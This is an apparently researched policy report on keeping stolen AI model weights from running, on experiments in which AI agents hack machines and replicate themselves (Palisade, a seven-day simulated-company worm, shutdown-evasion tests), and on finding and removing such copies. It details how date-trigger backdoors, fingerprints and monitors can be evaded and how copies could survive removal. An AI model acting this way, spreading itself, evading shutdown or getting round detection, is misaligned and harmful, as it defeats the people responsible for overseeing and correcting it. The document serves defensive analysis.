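Many commercial programs contact the vendor's server to confirm that the user's license is still valid. A weights file can't do this by itself, so the developer would have to put the check in the program that loads it. Whoever controls the computer can delete the check, block the connection, set back the clock or load the weights with different software. Any secret the check relies on is also stored on the thief's computer.

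Some older file formats for weights can carry code that runs when someone opens the file. A developer could use this to hide code that sends back the thief's network address. This might catch a careless thief, but one who first opened the file on a disconnected machine could remove the code by converting the file to a format that stores only numbers.

A developer could also train a model to become useless after a certain date. But the model has no clock, so it can get the date only from the text it receives. The holder could leave the date out or give a false one.

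Some evidence suggests that a date trigger would survive ordinary retraining. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behavior persisted through standard safety training, but that training did not target the trigger. A holder who suspected a date lock could try different years and retrain the model on any that made it misbehave. The developer would also be hiding a fault in a product that its own customers use.

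Some products sold as kill switches for AI have a similar limit. Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, can stop a single request, an agent or a company's whole account by blocking the credentials that agents need, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. That could stop a company's own agents from reaching its systems, but it would not affect a stolen model that runs on someone else's computer and doesn't need those credentials.

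Software checks are useful when a customer holds a legitimate copy and wants to keep doing business with the developer. Gekker and colleagues consider software controls alone insufficient against advanced attackers.

### Chips that need a renewable license

A lock built into AI chips could work even if the developer had left the model's weights unprotected. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid operating license.

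Such a license could be a short file that an issuer signs with a private key. The chip would contain a matching public key, which is enough to check the signature but not to forge one. The license would cover a fixed period or amount of computing, after which the chip would stop or slow down until a new license arrived. The private key would stay with the issuer, so taking a chip apart would not reveal it. A thief could instead try to make the chip skip the check.

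Licensing has an advantage over a remote off switch because a responder would only have to withhold the next license, not reach the holder's chips, which might be offline. According to Axios, CNAS thinks versions of the technology already exist but need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the most advanced chips would also have to coordinate so that all of those chips include the technology.

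Because the license would not depend on what the chip was running, someone with a stolen model could rent licensed servers and run it on them like any other customer. Licensing would help once responders knew whose chips were running the copy, or if a government was willing to cut off a whole company or country.

### Chips that report their location

Location checks use a simpler mechanism. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and returns it. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the time taken sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

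maximum distance in kilometers = round-trip time in milliseconds × 200 ÷ 2

Dividing by two accounts for the signal's round trip. If a smuggler moved a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, a server in Singapore would wait at least 26 milliseconds for a reply. The smuggler could lengthen this delay but not shorten it, so the chip could not appear closer than it was. Someone who extracted the chip's signing key could defeat the check by answering from another machine in Singapore.

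Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to identify a country in most cases, but not a building. To reach that accuracy, the server would have to account for delays as small as about a third of a millisecond.

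Nvidia first developed its location check as an optional software update that relies on its chips' confidential computing features (Reuters, 2025, *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*). On November 30, 2026, the company said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in AI) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The system covers more than 100,000 data-center chips and estimates their locations from server data and signal delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start.

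### What Congress is considering

Lawmakers in Washington have concentrated on tracking chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, aims to detect advanced AI chips that smugglers divert to places such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Commerce Department would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, costing $12 million through 2031.

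A version offered in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is far from a lock on stolen models. It would let the Commerce Department choose among on-site audits, statements from trusted companies, location checks and other methods. It would apply only to exported data-center chips and exclude any chip in the United States. It also states that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a block on use outside a set area, or physical changes to hardware for location checks.

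The Chip Security Act's deadlines are long for a field in which open-weight models catch up within months. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, notes that the committee's version of the bill extended the original deadline for basic tracking from 180 days after enactment to one year. Rehman adds that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years, and objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require surprise ones, so a smuggler would have time to move the chips.

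On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the act to the defense bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The bill's text, which a senior House Republican released five days later, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). It would also make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips. This export control would not make the chips themselves need a license to run. Congress was on track to pass the chip measures within days (The Business Times, 2026, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*).

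Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the act, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced chips and verify those licenses before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This would go further than the act and be much closer to what CNAS proposed.

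### The dispute over an off switch

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, made the main objection, arguing that a kill switch in a chip would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states could exploit. His example was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip from the 1990s that gave the US government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found weaknesses in it, and the project failed. Reber rejected the comparison with a phone's remote-wipe feature because the phone's owner chooses whether to use it.

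If chips in hospitals, banks and power companies all needed regular licenses from one issuer, anyone who disrupted the issuer could stop them all. Anyone who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licenses, which would make the lock useless. Foreign customers might also refuse to buy chips that the US government could turn off. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

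Supporters can reply that a licensing system need not be secret. Outside researchers could try to break the design before anyone relied on it, and several organizations could each hold part of the signing key. Supporters can also point out that data-center chips already accept updates signed by their manufacturer, so someone who stole the right key might already be able to disable them. These are good answers to the charge that any off switch must be a secret backdoor, but they don't remove the risk of a mass shutdown.

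This risk is hard to avoid because longer licenses also give the holder of a stolen model more time to run it. With 30-day licenses, an interruption of a few days would do little harm, but the holder might keep running the model for a month. One-day licenses would stop the holder sooner, but an interruption lasting a day could shut down every customer.

The objection is much weaker against location checks, which don't stop a chip from working. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America, Foster recalled that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this," but they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision to require location software from some customers makes it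 harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone could build a safe off switch.

### Chips already in use

Chips already sold have no operating-license lock, and a thief doesn't need many of them. The three servers in the earlier estimate contain 24 H100s, while Nvidia has sold millions of data-center accelerators. If every new chip had a lock from tomorrow and the world's stock doubled each year, unlocked chips would be an eighth of the total after three years, but there would still be millions of them. Older chips also stay useful for years. The H100 came out in 2022 and was still a standard rental chip in late 2026.

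Software can add location checks to some existing chips, but a thief would have no reason to install it. A state could also use chips it designs and makes itself.

In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave their lowest readiness grade to hardware-based location tracking and usage restrictions, and their highest to tracking shipments through manufacturers and inspecting data centers. They warned that chips would become harder to locate the longer governments waited. Governments could start recording who bought which chips without waiting for new hardware, though these records would not stop a stolen model.

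| Mechanism | Which holders it works against | Available now? |
|---|---|---|
| **Encrypted weights, with the key released only to protected hardware** | Anyone who took only the encrypted file, including a state. It fails if the holder also has the key or took decrypted weights. | Yes, mainly for inference |
| **Secure weight module** | Potentially any thief, including a state with physical access. It would not prevent distillation. | No, probably several years away |
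| **Model that needs a password** | Someone who cannot or does not retrain the model | Only in research |
| **Model tied to particular hardware** | Someone who lacks the right chips and the skill to adapt the model | Only in early experiments |
| **Code that reports home or expires** | A customer who leaves the developer's software unchanged, or a careless thief | Yes |
| **Chip location checks** | A company using smuggled chips, if the chips still answer. The checks do not reveal which model is running. | Partly, through Nvidia's software |
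| **Renewable chip licenses** | An identified holder whose chips all have the lock. They miss older chips and rented ones with valid licenses. | No |

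## How fast copies can spread on their own

None of these locks protects open-weight models that people have already downloaded. An agent running on such a model, or on stolen weights, could in principle spread without a human holder by installing itself on one machine after another. Computer worms have spread in a similar way for decades, but each carries a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop it by fixing the flaws it uses. An agent can look for a different way into each machine. The faster its copies multiply, the faster responders would have to remove them.

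### Copying a model to a new machine

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) first tested the necessary skills separately. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) gave five leading models 86 tasks that covered obtaining resources, acquiring model weights, installing copies on new machines and keeping them there. The models were fairly good at obtaining computing power but weak at installing copies on it and keeping them running, and the study concluded that they posed no credible threat of self-replication. By the end of that year, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* showed that the success rate on its simplified replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60%.

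Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the whole sequence in May 2026. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), each run used two isolated environments on a server. One contained the agent and a set of weights, and the other ran a deliberately vulnerable web application. The researchers gave the agent a single prompt to take over the second environment and install the model there, with no further help. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

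| Model controlling the agent | Weights it copied | Runs in which it did not refuse | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 40 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 82 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 of 59 | 16 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 of 124 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 of 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 36 | 2 (6%) |
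| GPT-5 (2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 of 50 | 0 |

The percentages leave out refusals. That is reasonable for the Qwen models, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. But it overstates how often GPT-5.4 succeeds, because OpenAI hosts that model and it produced a working copy in only 15% of all its runs, including refusals.

Palisade also rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian one. The agent took over the second machine, copied its own weights, harness and original instructions there, and started the copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy to the fourth. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers then ended the experiment while the last copy was still working. This single chain shows that a model can spread this way, but it is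 little evidence of how often a model would succeed.

### Why the 81% does not compound

Claude Opus 4.6 installed a Qwen model rather than copying itself, because its own weights stayed with Anthropic. The Qwen model would then have to make the next copy, and it succeeds less often than Opus. Opus could install many Qwen copies one after another, but Anthropic could stop it by cutting off the account.

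When copies of Qwen3.5-122B attacked new targets, success fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The copies had the same weights as the original, and the targets differed at each step, so the fall doesn't show that the copies were getting worse. At the second step, the agents gained full control of the target in 94% of runs but got the weights onto it in only 19%. Air and colleagues attribute most late-stage failures to slow transfers and to agents running out of room for their working text. A better harness could probably prevent many of these failures.

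The targets were also far easier than most real ones. Each had one simple flaw and no defensive software, and the prompt gave the agent the target's address. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring.

### A week inside a simulated company

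*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on more varied targets and for much longer. The researchers, most of them in Toronto, built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines resembling a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. In each of 15 runs, they released one agent into the network and left it alone for seven days. The agent used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single accelerator.

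On average, the worm installed itself on 20.4 machines, or about 62% of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the first. Only 44% of individual attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but other copies kept trying, and they shared what they had learned. Once the agent controlled a machine, it installed itself there 88% of the time, using tools the researchers had built for the purpose. In Palisade's study, the corresponding rate was 83% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57% for Qwen3.6-27B, although those agents also had to install the weights.

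Most of these 20 installations did not include the weights, because only five of the 33 machines represented ones with accelerators. On the others, the agent installed its harness and sent requests to a model running elsewhere. A responder who found and shut down every machine running the model could therefore disable the rest, at least until their harnesses connected to another model. But the worm could redirect requests if a machine running the model failed, and it could break into a cleaned machine again.

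In the main runs, a shared pool of accelerators did the inference, so the agent didn't have to install the model. Guan and colleagues tested installation separately, and the agent succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). They acknowledge that the shared pool may have made the spread look faster. Every machine in the network also had at least one flaw, and none had defensive software. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding.

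### A simple model of growth and removal

Suppose that in each round, every running copy makes one more with probability *p*. Responders then remove each copy, old or new, with probability *q*. If there are *N* copies at the start, the average number at the end is:

N × (1 + p) × (1 − q)

The number shrinks only if (1 + p)(1 − q) is less than 1, which means q must be greater than p ÷ (1 + p). The table uses success rates from Palisade's study and assumes that a round takes an hour, slightly longer than a step in the four-country chain.

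| *p* | Source of the rate | Doubling time without removal | Copies after one day without removal | Removal needed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | Qwen3.5-122B, when each new copy had to be started by the agent that made it | 12 hours | 4 | More than 6% |
| 0.19 | Qwen3.5-122B, first step | 4 hours | 65 | More than 16% |
| 0.33 | Qwen3.6-27B, first step | 2.4 hours | 940 | More than 25% |
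| 0.81 | Claude Opus 4.6 installing Qwen | 1.2 hours | 1.5 million | More than 45% |

The last row describes a model that copies itself as reliably as Opus 4.6 installed Qwen. Nobody has demonstrated such a model. The first row may be the most realistic for an unattended Qwen3.5-122B, but it is based on two successes in 32 runs.

Removing a quarter of all copies every hour would be difficult. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If half of the copies lasted that long, the hourly removal rate would be about 0.3%, and the number of copies would grow whenever *p* was above roughly 0.3%. Responders would need ways to remove many copies at once, such as action by a cloud company or network operator, because they could not rely on the owners of infected machines to find them one at a time.

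Delay also makes removal take longer. At *p* = 0.33, one copy becomes about 940 on average after a day without removal. If responders then removed half of the copies every hour, they would need about 17 hours to bring the average back down to one. If they removed 30% an hour, they would need four days.

These growth rates are averages, and luck matters a great deal while there are few copies. With *p* = 0.33 and 10% of copies removed each hour, the number of copies grows by about 20% an hour on average, but a single copy and all its descendants still have about a 26% chance of dying out. If there are ten copies and their fates are independent, the chance that all ten lines die out is below two in a million. A fairly weak response could therefore end an outbreak in its first hours but would almost certainly fail a day later.

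### The supply of machines

The model's most important omission is the need to find suitable machines. To reach 1.5 million copies in a day, the agent would have to find that many vulnerable machines with enough accelerator memory. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main obstacle to self-replication outside the laboratory, but they did not test this step. If the search lengthened each round from an hour to a day, the doubling time for Qwen3.6-27B would rise from 2.4 hours to 2.4 days.

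A limited supply also caps the total. Let *K* be the number of machines that the agent could take over and use, and suppose that its chance of success falls in proportion as they fill up, to p × (1 − N/K). The number of copies then levels off when new copies just replace the ones that responders remove:

N ÷ K = 1 − q ÷ (p × (1 − q))

With *p* = 0.33 and *q* = 0.10, the share of suitable machines running copies would level off at about 66%, because the agent would keep retaking machines that responders had cleaned. If responders also fixed the flaw that let the agent in, *K* would shrink. Cleaning machines without fixing that flaw therefore achieves much less than one would expect from the removal rate.

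The Toronto experiment provides a rough check on the model. With *p* = 0.33, hourly rounds, 33 machines and no removal, this version predicts 20 copies after about 13 hours. The worm averaged 20 copies after seven days, and its growth was roughly linear at first, not exponential, before it slowed. Some machines were hard to break into, and each attempt took time. Hourly rounds are probably too fast except against a series of easy targets.

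Size further limits the supply of machines that can host a copy, because the largest models need several linked servers. Larger models also take longer to transfer. At one gigabit per second, the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B take about 16 minutes, while a terabyte takes more than two hours. A stolen leading model might be the best at spreading but have the fewest machines it can run on, so it might do better to spread a smaller model instead, which is what Opus 4.6 did in Palisade's test.

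Very small models could spread to far more devices. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports Anthropic's experiments with cheap household devices. A model with 9 billion parameters got inference running on eight of the nine types of hardware the researchers tried. They also got a model with 26 billion parameters running on 15 linked Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that this larger model produced only 0.39 tokens per second. That is about 34,000 tokens a day. The hosted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro produces that many in just over seven minutes.

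In a separate test on eight simulated Android devices, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. The researchers had removed a login requirement, so they treat this as an upper limit. GLM-5.2 is also too large to run on such devices. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that the number of copies of a self-replicating one might double every few days. At that pace, responders would have much longer to act than in Palisade's chain, but they might have to clean thousands of devices whose owners never check them.

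### What survival takes besides copying

A person who holds a stolen model pays the bills, replaces broken machines and moves the files when someone comes looking. Copies without a holder would have to do all this themselves. In a 2024 analysis of "rogue replication", METR considered how agents might earn or steal money, acquire hardware and avoid shutdown. It found no decisive barrier to agents doing this on a large scale once models were capable enough. METR relied on reasoning and conversations with experts, since no model at the time could do what the analysis described.

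**Hardware and money.** Air and colleagues estimate that renting the single accelerator Qwen3.6-27B needs costs $1 to $2 an hour. A thousand copies would need $24,000 to $48,000 a day, and a way to pay without revealing that they were AI models. They might get the money through fraud. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions an experimental agent that mined cryptocurrency without permission, though mining on rented accelerators would be unlikely to cover the rent. Hijacked machines cost nothing, but their owners may notice the slowdown or the electricity bill.

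Copies that spread quickly are easier to notice because they scan networks, move large files and keep accelerators busy. A cautious agent could spread more slowly, but its population could withstand fewer losses. If caution halved *p* from 0.33 to 0.165, the removal rate needed to shrink the population would fall from 25% to 14%. Spreading slowly would help the agent only if it made copies considerably harder to find.

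**Reacting to removal.** An agent also has to understand why its copies are disappearing. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 21 model variants. Each agent ran as a service on a computer cluster, with instructions to keep the service available while an automated process repeatedly shut down its instances. Eighteen variants launched an additional instance in at least some trials, but only seven ever set up a separate service that the process wasn't targeting, which was the step that worked. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in 70% of trials. Many others kept adding instances to the group that was being shut down.

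Liu and colleagues had already given the agents access to the cluster, so launching an instance took little more than one command. Most of the models dated from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Still, the results are good evidence that a model's success at making copies doesn't show it can keep them running, because the two take different skills.

Some agents could avoid the hardware problem by copying themselves without the model's weights. *Personality self replicators* points out that the files that define an agent in a framework such as OpenClaw (its instructions and memories) total about 50 kilobytes. That is less than a two-millionth of the size of Qwen3.5-122B. Such an agent could copy itself almost instantly to any ordinary computer, but whoever ran the model it depended on could cut off its access.

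Survival also requires an agent that keeps trying to spread. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had seen no model spontaneously attempt to replicate, and the Palisade and Toronto agents were following instructions to spread. Liu and colleagues' agents were not told to copy themselves, but their task gave them a reason to. The lack of spontaneous attempts is limited reassurance, since a person could give an agent the goal once and have no further involvement. Experts told Live Science that they worried more about criminals using such agents than about models starting to spread on their own.

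### The early-2026 judgement and later results

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* judged that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, including operating on their own for long periods. Several later results weaken that judgement. The Toronto worm ran for a week without human help, using a model from 2025, and in Palisade's chain each copy continued the work of the last.

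Models have also improved since. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded that trend. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's set of 70 hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A model with freely available weights now has roughly the hacking skill of Opus 4.6, which scored 81% in Palisade's test. Unlike Opus, it could copy itself if it found large enough machines.

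According to Wiblin, METR concluded in a May report that models had the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments inside AI companies. Such a deployment would use the developer's own machines, so it would not have to find hardware or money outside the company, but the developer could still switch those machines off.

No published experiment has shown copies finding suitable machines on the open internet, paying their own running costs for months or surviving a determined effort to remove them. In October, Sourbut, who worked on RepliBench, still classed full escape as hypothetical but perhaps near (*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, 2026), which seems right. The February judgement is still defensible for lasting survival, but it is out of date for copying and for running unattended for a week or so in an undefended network.

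Leading developers have meanwhile given self-replication less weight in their release rules. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic removed it in 2026 from the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release.

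## Finding running copies and taking them down

To shrink a population of self-spreading copies, responders have to find them faster than new ones appear. A person who quietly runs one stolen copy may be even harder to find, because a rented server running it looks much like any other. In either case, investigators have to recognize the model and locate the machine before anyone can remove the copy.

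### Recognizing the model

A hash search would miss an altered copy. To recognize one, investigators need a fingerprint, a set of measurements that stays similar after someone fine-tunes or compresses the model. Some developers plant a fingerprint, for example by training the model to give an odd answer to a secret question. Other methods measure traits the model already has.

Fingerprints work best when investigators have the weights. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 200 test inputs through each model and recorded how much each layer changed the model's internal numbers. They counted two models as related if their records had a similarity of at least 0.5. Among 56 models from seven families, the method correctly classified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated pairs. It also scored above 0.999 on a version of Llama 2 with 700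 billion tokens of further training, whereas an older method based on the weights scored below 0.02. Another older method, REEF, wrongly matched every unrelated pair.

The models in that test had at most 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest ones. Merging can also defeat a fingerprint. *SELF* (2025) reports 99.6% accuracy on a benchmark of 65 models, but its main failure was a merged model that contained very little of the original.

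Until investigators find a copy, they seldom have its weights. If the holder offers the model as a service, investigators can still question it, but its answers vary from one run to the next, so they are less reliable as evidence. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*. They put about 20 ordinary questions to a suspect model, then calculated how likely the original model and three unrelated models would each have been to produce each token of its answers. If the answers fit the original much better than the others, the suspect probably derives from it.

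This method was 82 to 96% accurate, depending on the original model. With the threshold set to allow 3% false alarms, it found between 54% and 100% of derived models. Rounding the weights or changing the instructions made little difference, but fine-tuning and merging weakened the match. Yang and colleagues recommend treating the result as supporting evidence, because a false match could lead to an unfair accusation. False matches would also outnumber real ones in a broad search. If investigators tested 10,000 services and one was running the stolen model, a 3% rate would produce about 300 false alarms.

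Besides fine-tuning a model, a hostile host can attack its fingerprint directly. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, 2025) attacked ten fingerprints that identify a model by its answers and completely evaded eight, while keeping the model useful to ordinary customers. One attack blocks the model's most likely first words, which are usually where a memorized secret answer begins. Another rejects questions that look like gibberish. *DNF* (2026) found that one planted fingerprint, Instructional Fingerprinting, survived further fine-tuning 100% of the time, while another fell to 0%. But Instructional Fingerprinting was also among the eight that Nasery and colleagues evaded, so surviving fine-tuning is a poor guide to whether a fingerprint will withstand a deliberate attack. Yang and colleagues' method avoids secret answers and strange questions,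 but they have not yet tested it against a thief who knows about it.

An AI agent's conversations with people can help identify it. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, identified which of six known models was speaking with 98% accuracy. They also tested whether two conversations could be matched to the same agent, meaning the same model with the same standing instructions. Given one matching and one non-matching pair, their system ranked the matching pair higher 77% of the time, rising to 94% when it had 50 conversations from each agent. An investigator could use this to link several scams to one operation, even without knowing which model it used.

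*Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) describes how outsiders identified an anonymous hosted model called Ox Alpha as one of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 line in August 2026, three days before the company confirmed it. Part of the evidence was how the service split text into tokens, which revealed the model's family but not its exact version. That version turned out to have a new design. Someone looking for a stolen model would have the same difficulty identifying the exact version if its developer had also published related models.

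Methods that rely on a model's answers work only if the investigator can query the copy, so they fail when a state runs the model on a closed network.

### Cloud records and network traffic

A cloud company knows who pays for each server, how long it runs and how much data goes in and out. These records are most useful once investigators have a lead, such as a network address used in an attack, which the company can connect to a customer. They are much less useful for finding a stolen model without a lead, because a customer who uploads a terabyte and keeps 24 accelerators busy all day might be running Kimi K3.1 Pro legally. The cloud company usually doesn't look at what is in a customer's memory, and confidential computing, which developers want for protecting their own weights, would also prevent it from seeing a thief's copy.

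Customer checks can reveal a running copy only if the customer's identity is suspicious. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for using advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says the rule should stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing in third countries. The rule gives cloud companies a reason to find out who owns their customers, which could expose a Chinese company running a stolen model. It would not cover a criminal with a European front company or an agent on a hijacked server, where the paying customer is the victim.

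Network traffic can sometimes reveal which model is running, even when it is encrypted. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) used only the size, direction and timing of data packets to identify which of ten models was answering. Accuracy averaged 97.7% across the models, compared with 10% for guessing. But the observer needs access to the connection and sample traffic from every candidate model. Every test sample also came from one of the ten models, whereas an investigator would be looking for one model among thousands of unrelated services.

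This could help against a worm like the one in the Toronto experiment, where most infected machines sent their requests to a model running elsewhere. Responders could trace those requests to the machines running the model. If the model and its harness run on the same machine, there are no such requests to trace over the network.

Software on the machine can look for agents instead. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, built a detector for Windows computers and tested it on one workstation with 12 artificial agents. Two simple rules based on behavior alone also flagged every comparison program that did the same things without AI. A lot of ordinary software runs commands while connected to a remote service. Their detector avoided these false alarms by checking whether the program was connected to a known AI service, but when an agent connected only now and then, only about one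 scan in three caught it.

If each hourly scan had an independent one-in-three chance of catching the agent, 12 scans would catch it more than 99% of the time. But a stolen model on a private server would not be on the list of known AI services, so repeated scans might never find it.

### Intelligence work and copies on a shelf

Spy agencies and police can learn things that network scans can't reveal by recruiting an employee of the company that has the model, intercepting messages between buyers and sellers, or breaking into the holder's network. These methods suit a copy held by an organization, because several people probably know about it. If copies spread without a holder, there is no employee to recruit, but the copies may still leave a trail of payments and stolen accounts.

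Intelligence agencies also watch for agreed warning signs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts that practice to AI. It proposes seven indicators, including deception and the unauthorized acquisition of resources, and a scale from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental failure of control). A government could use the scale to decide when to put responders on alert, but it would need other evidence to locate any machine running the model.

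A copy that nobody is running is the hardest to find. A file on a disconnected drive produces no responses or network traffic and uses no electricity, so investigators can find it only by searching the right place or being told about it.

### How police clean up infected computers

The closest precedent for removing many copies at once is the takedown of a botnet, a network of malware-infected computers that criminals or spies control remotely. These machines regularly contact a server for instructions. Responders seize that server, or take over its address, so that the machines contact them instead. The responders may then send a command or update that disables the malware.

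| Network | Scale | How responders reached the machines | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GameOver Zeus, 2014** | 500,000 to 1 million computers | They fed infected machines false addresses, which led them to a server under court-approved control. | Nearly all active machines were out of the criminals' hands within weeks, but the number of infections had fallen by only 31%. |
| **Emotet, 2021** | More than 1.6 million computers over about nine months | Police from eight countries took over hundreds of servers in January and distributed an update that disabled the malware in April. | Emotet returned in November. |
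| **PlugX, 2025** | About 2.5 million network addresses over six months | A French security company took over the address of an abandoned control server, and the malware had a built-in command to delete itself. | The FBI removed it from 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. Copies on unplugged USB drives survived. |

Emotet came back with help from another botnet, TrickBot. Microsoft and its partners had tried to destroy TrickBot in October 2020, disabling 120 of the 128 servers they had identified. It recovered, and a year later its operators used machines they still controlled to install a new version of Emotet. The police had dismantled Emotet thoroughly, but criminals who still had the program and access to other infected computers could rebuild it.

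Malware can be cheap to take down if it has a built-in command to delete itself, as PlugX did. A French company, Sekoia, paid $7 for the network address that infected machines were still contacting. In the United States, a judge issued a series of warrants that let the FBI send the deletion command to machines whose owners didn't know they were infected. The FBI first tested that the command didn't affect other files.

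### Where the comparison breaks down

Machines infected with Emotet relied on its operators' servers for instructions. An agent with its own weights and harness can decide what to do by itself, so seizing a server may have no effect on it. Responders also can't send it a deletion command unless its developer or a careless user built one in. Ukrainian police arrested two suspected members of the Emotet group during the operation, but copies of an agent that spread without a holder have no operators to arrest.

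GameOver Zeus is a better comparison for copies that cooperate, because its machines relayed commands and addresses to one another. Responders defeated it by joining the network and passing on false information. The same method might work against agents that share notes, as the Toronto worm's copies did. But a capable agent might notice that the false notes made no sense, and copies that don't communicate would never receive them.

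Some differences between malware and AI models favor the responders. A capable model needs powerful accelerators, while malware can run on an ordinary home computer. A data center operator looking for a model therefore has far fewer machines to check than a national police force looking for malware on home computers.

Responders should find out early where inference happens. If it happens in a few places, a takedown could work much like the one against Emotet. If every machine runs its own model, responders have to reach each one separately or cut off something that all of them need.

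### Containment, then neutralization

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its response plan on the five things an AI system needs to operate: data centers, networks, autonomous robots, factories and electric power. Containment restricts enough of these that the system can no longer act freely, but people can't safely restore what they shut down until the system is neutralized.

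The plan separates accidents from adversaries. In an accident, such as trading agents driving one another into a spiral, an automatic circuit breaker can interrupt the process and people can reset it soon afterwards. An AI that is deliberately resisting control calls for steps that officials authorize one at a time and keep in place until they have verified the result. Gruetzemacher also grades the response by its cost to everyone else:

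- **Class 0** stays within about one data center. OpenAI's shutdown of its own test runs in July would probably belong here.
- **Class 1** closes computing clusters or whole cloud regions, disrupts parts of the network or disables robots.
- **Class 2** shuts down critical infrastructure such as power across wide areas. Gruetzemacher would reserve it for an imminent threat to humanity's control of its future, since the shutdown itself could be catastrophic.

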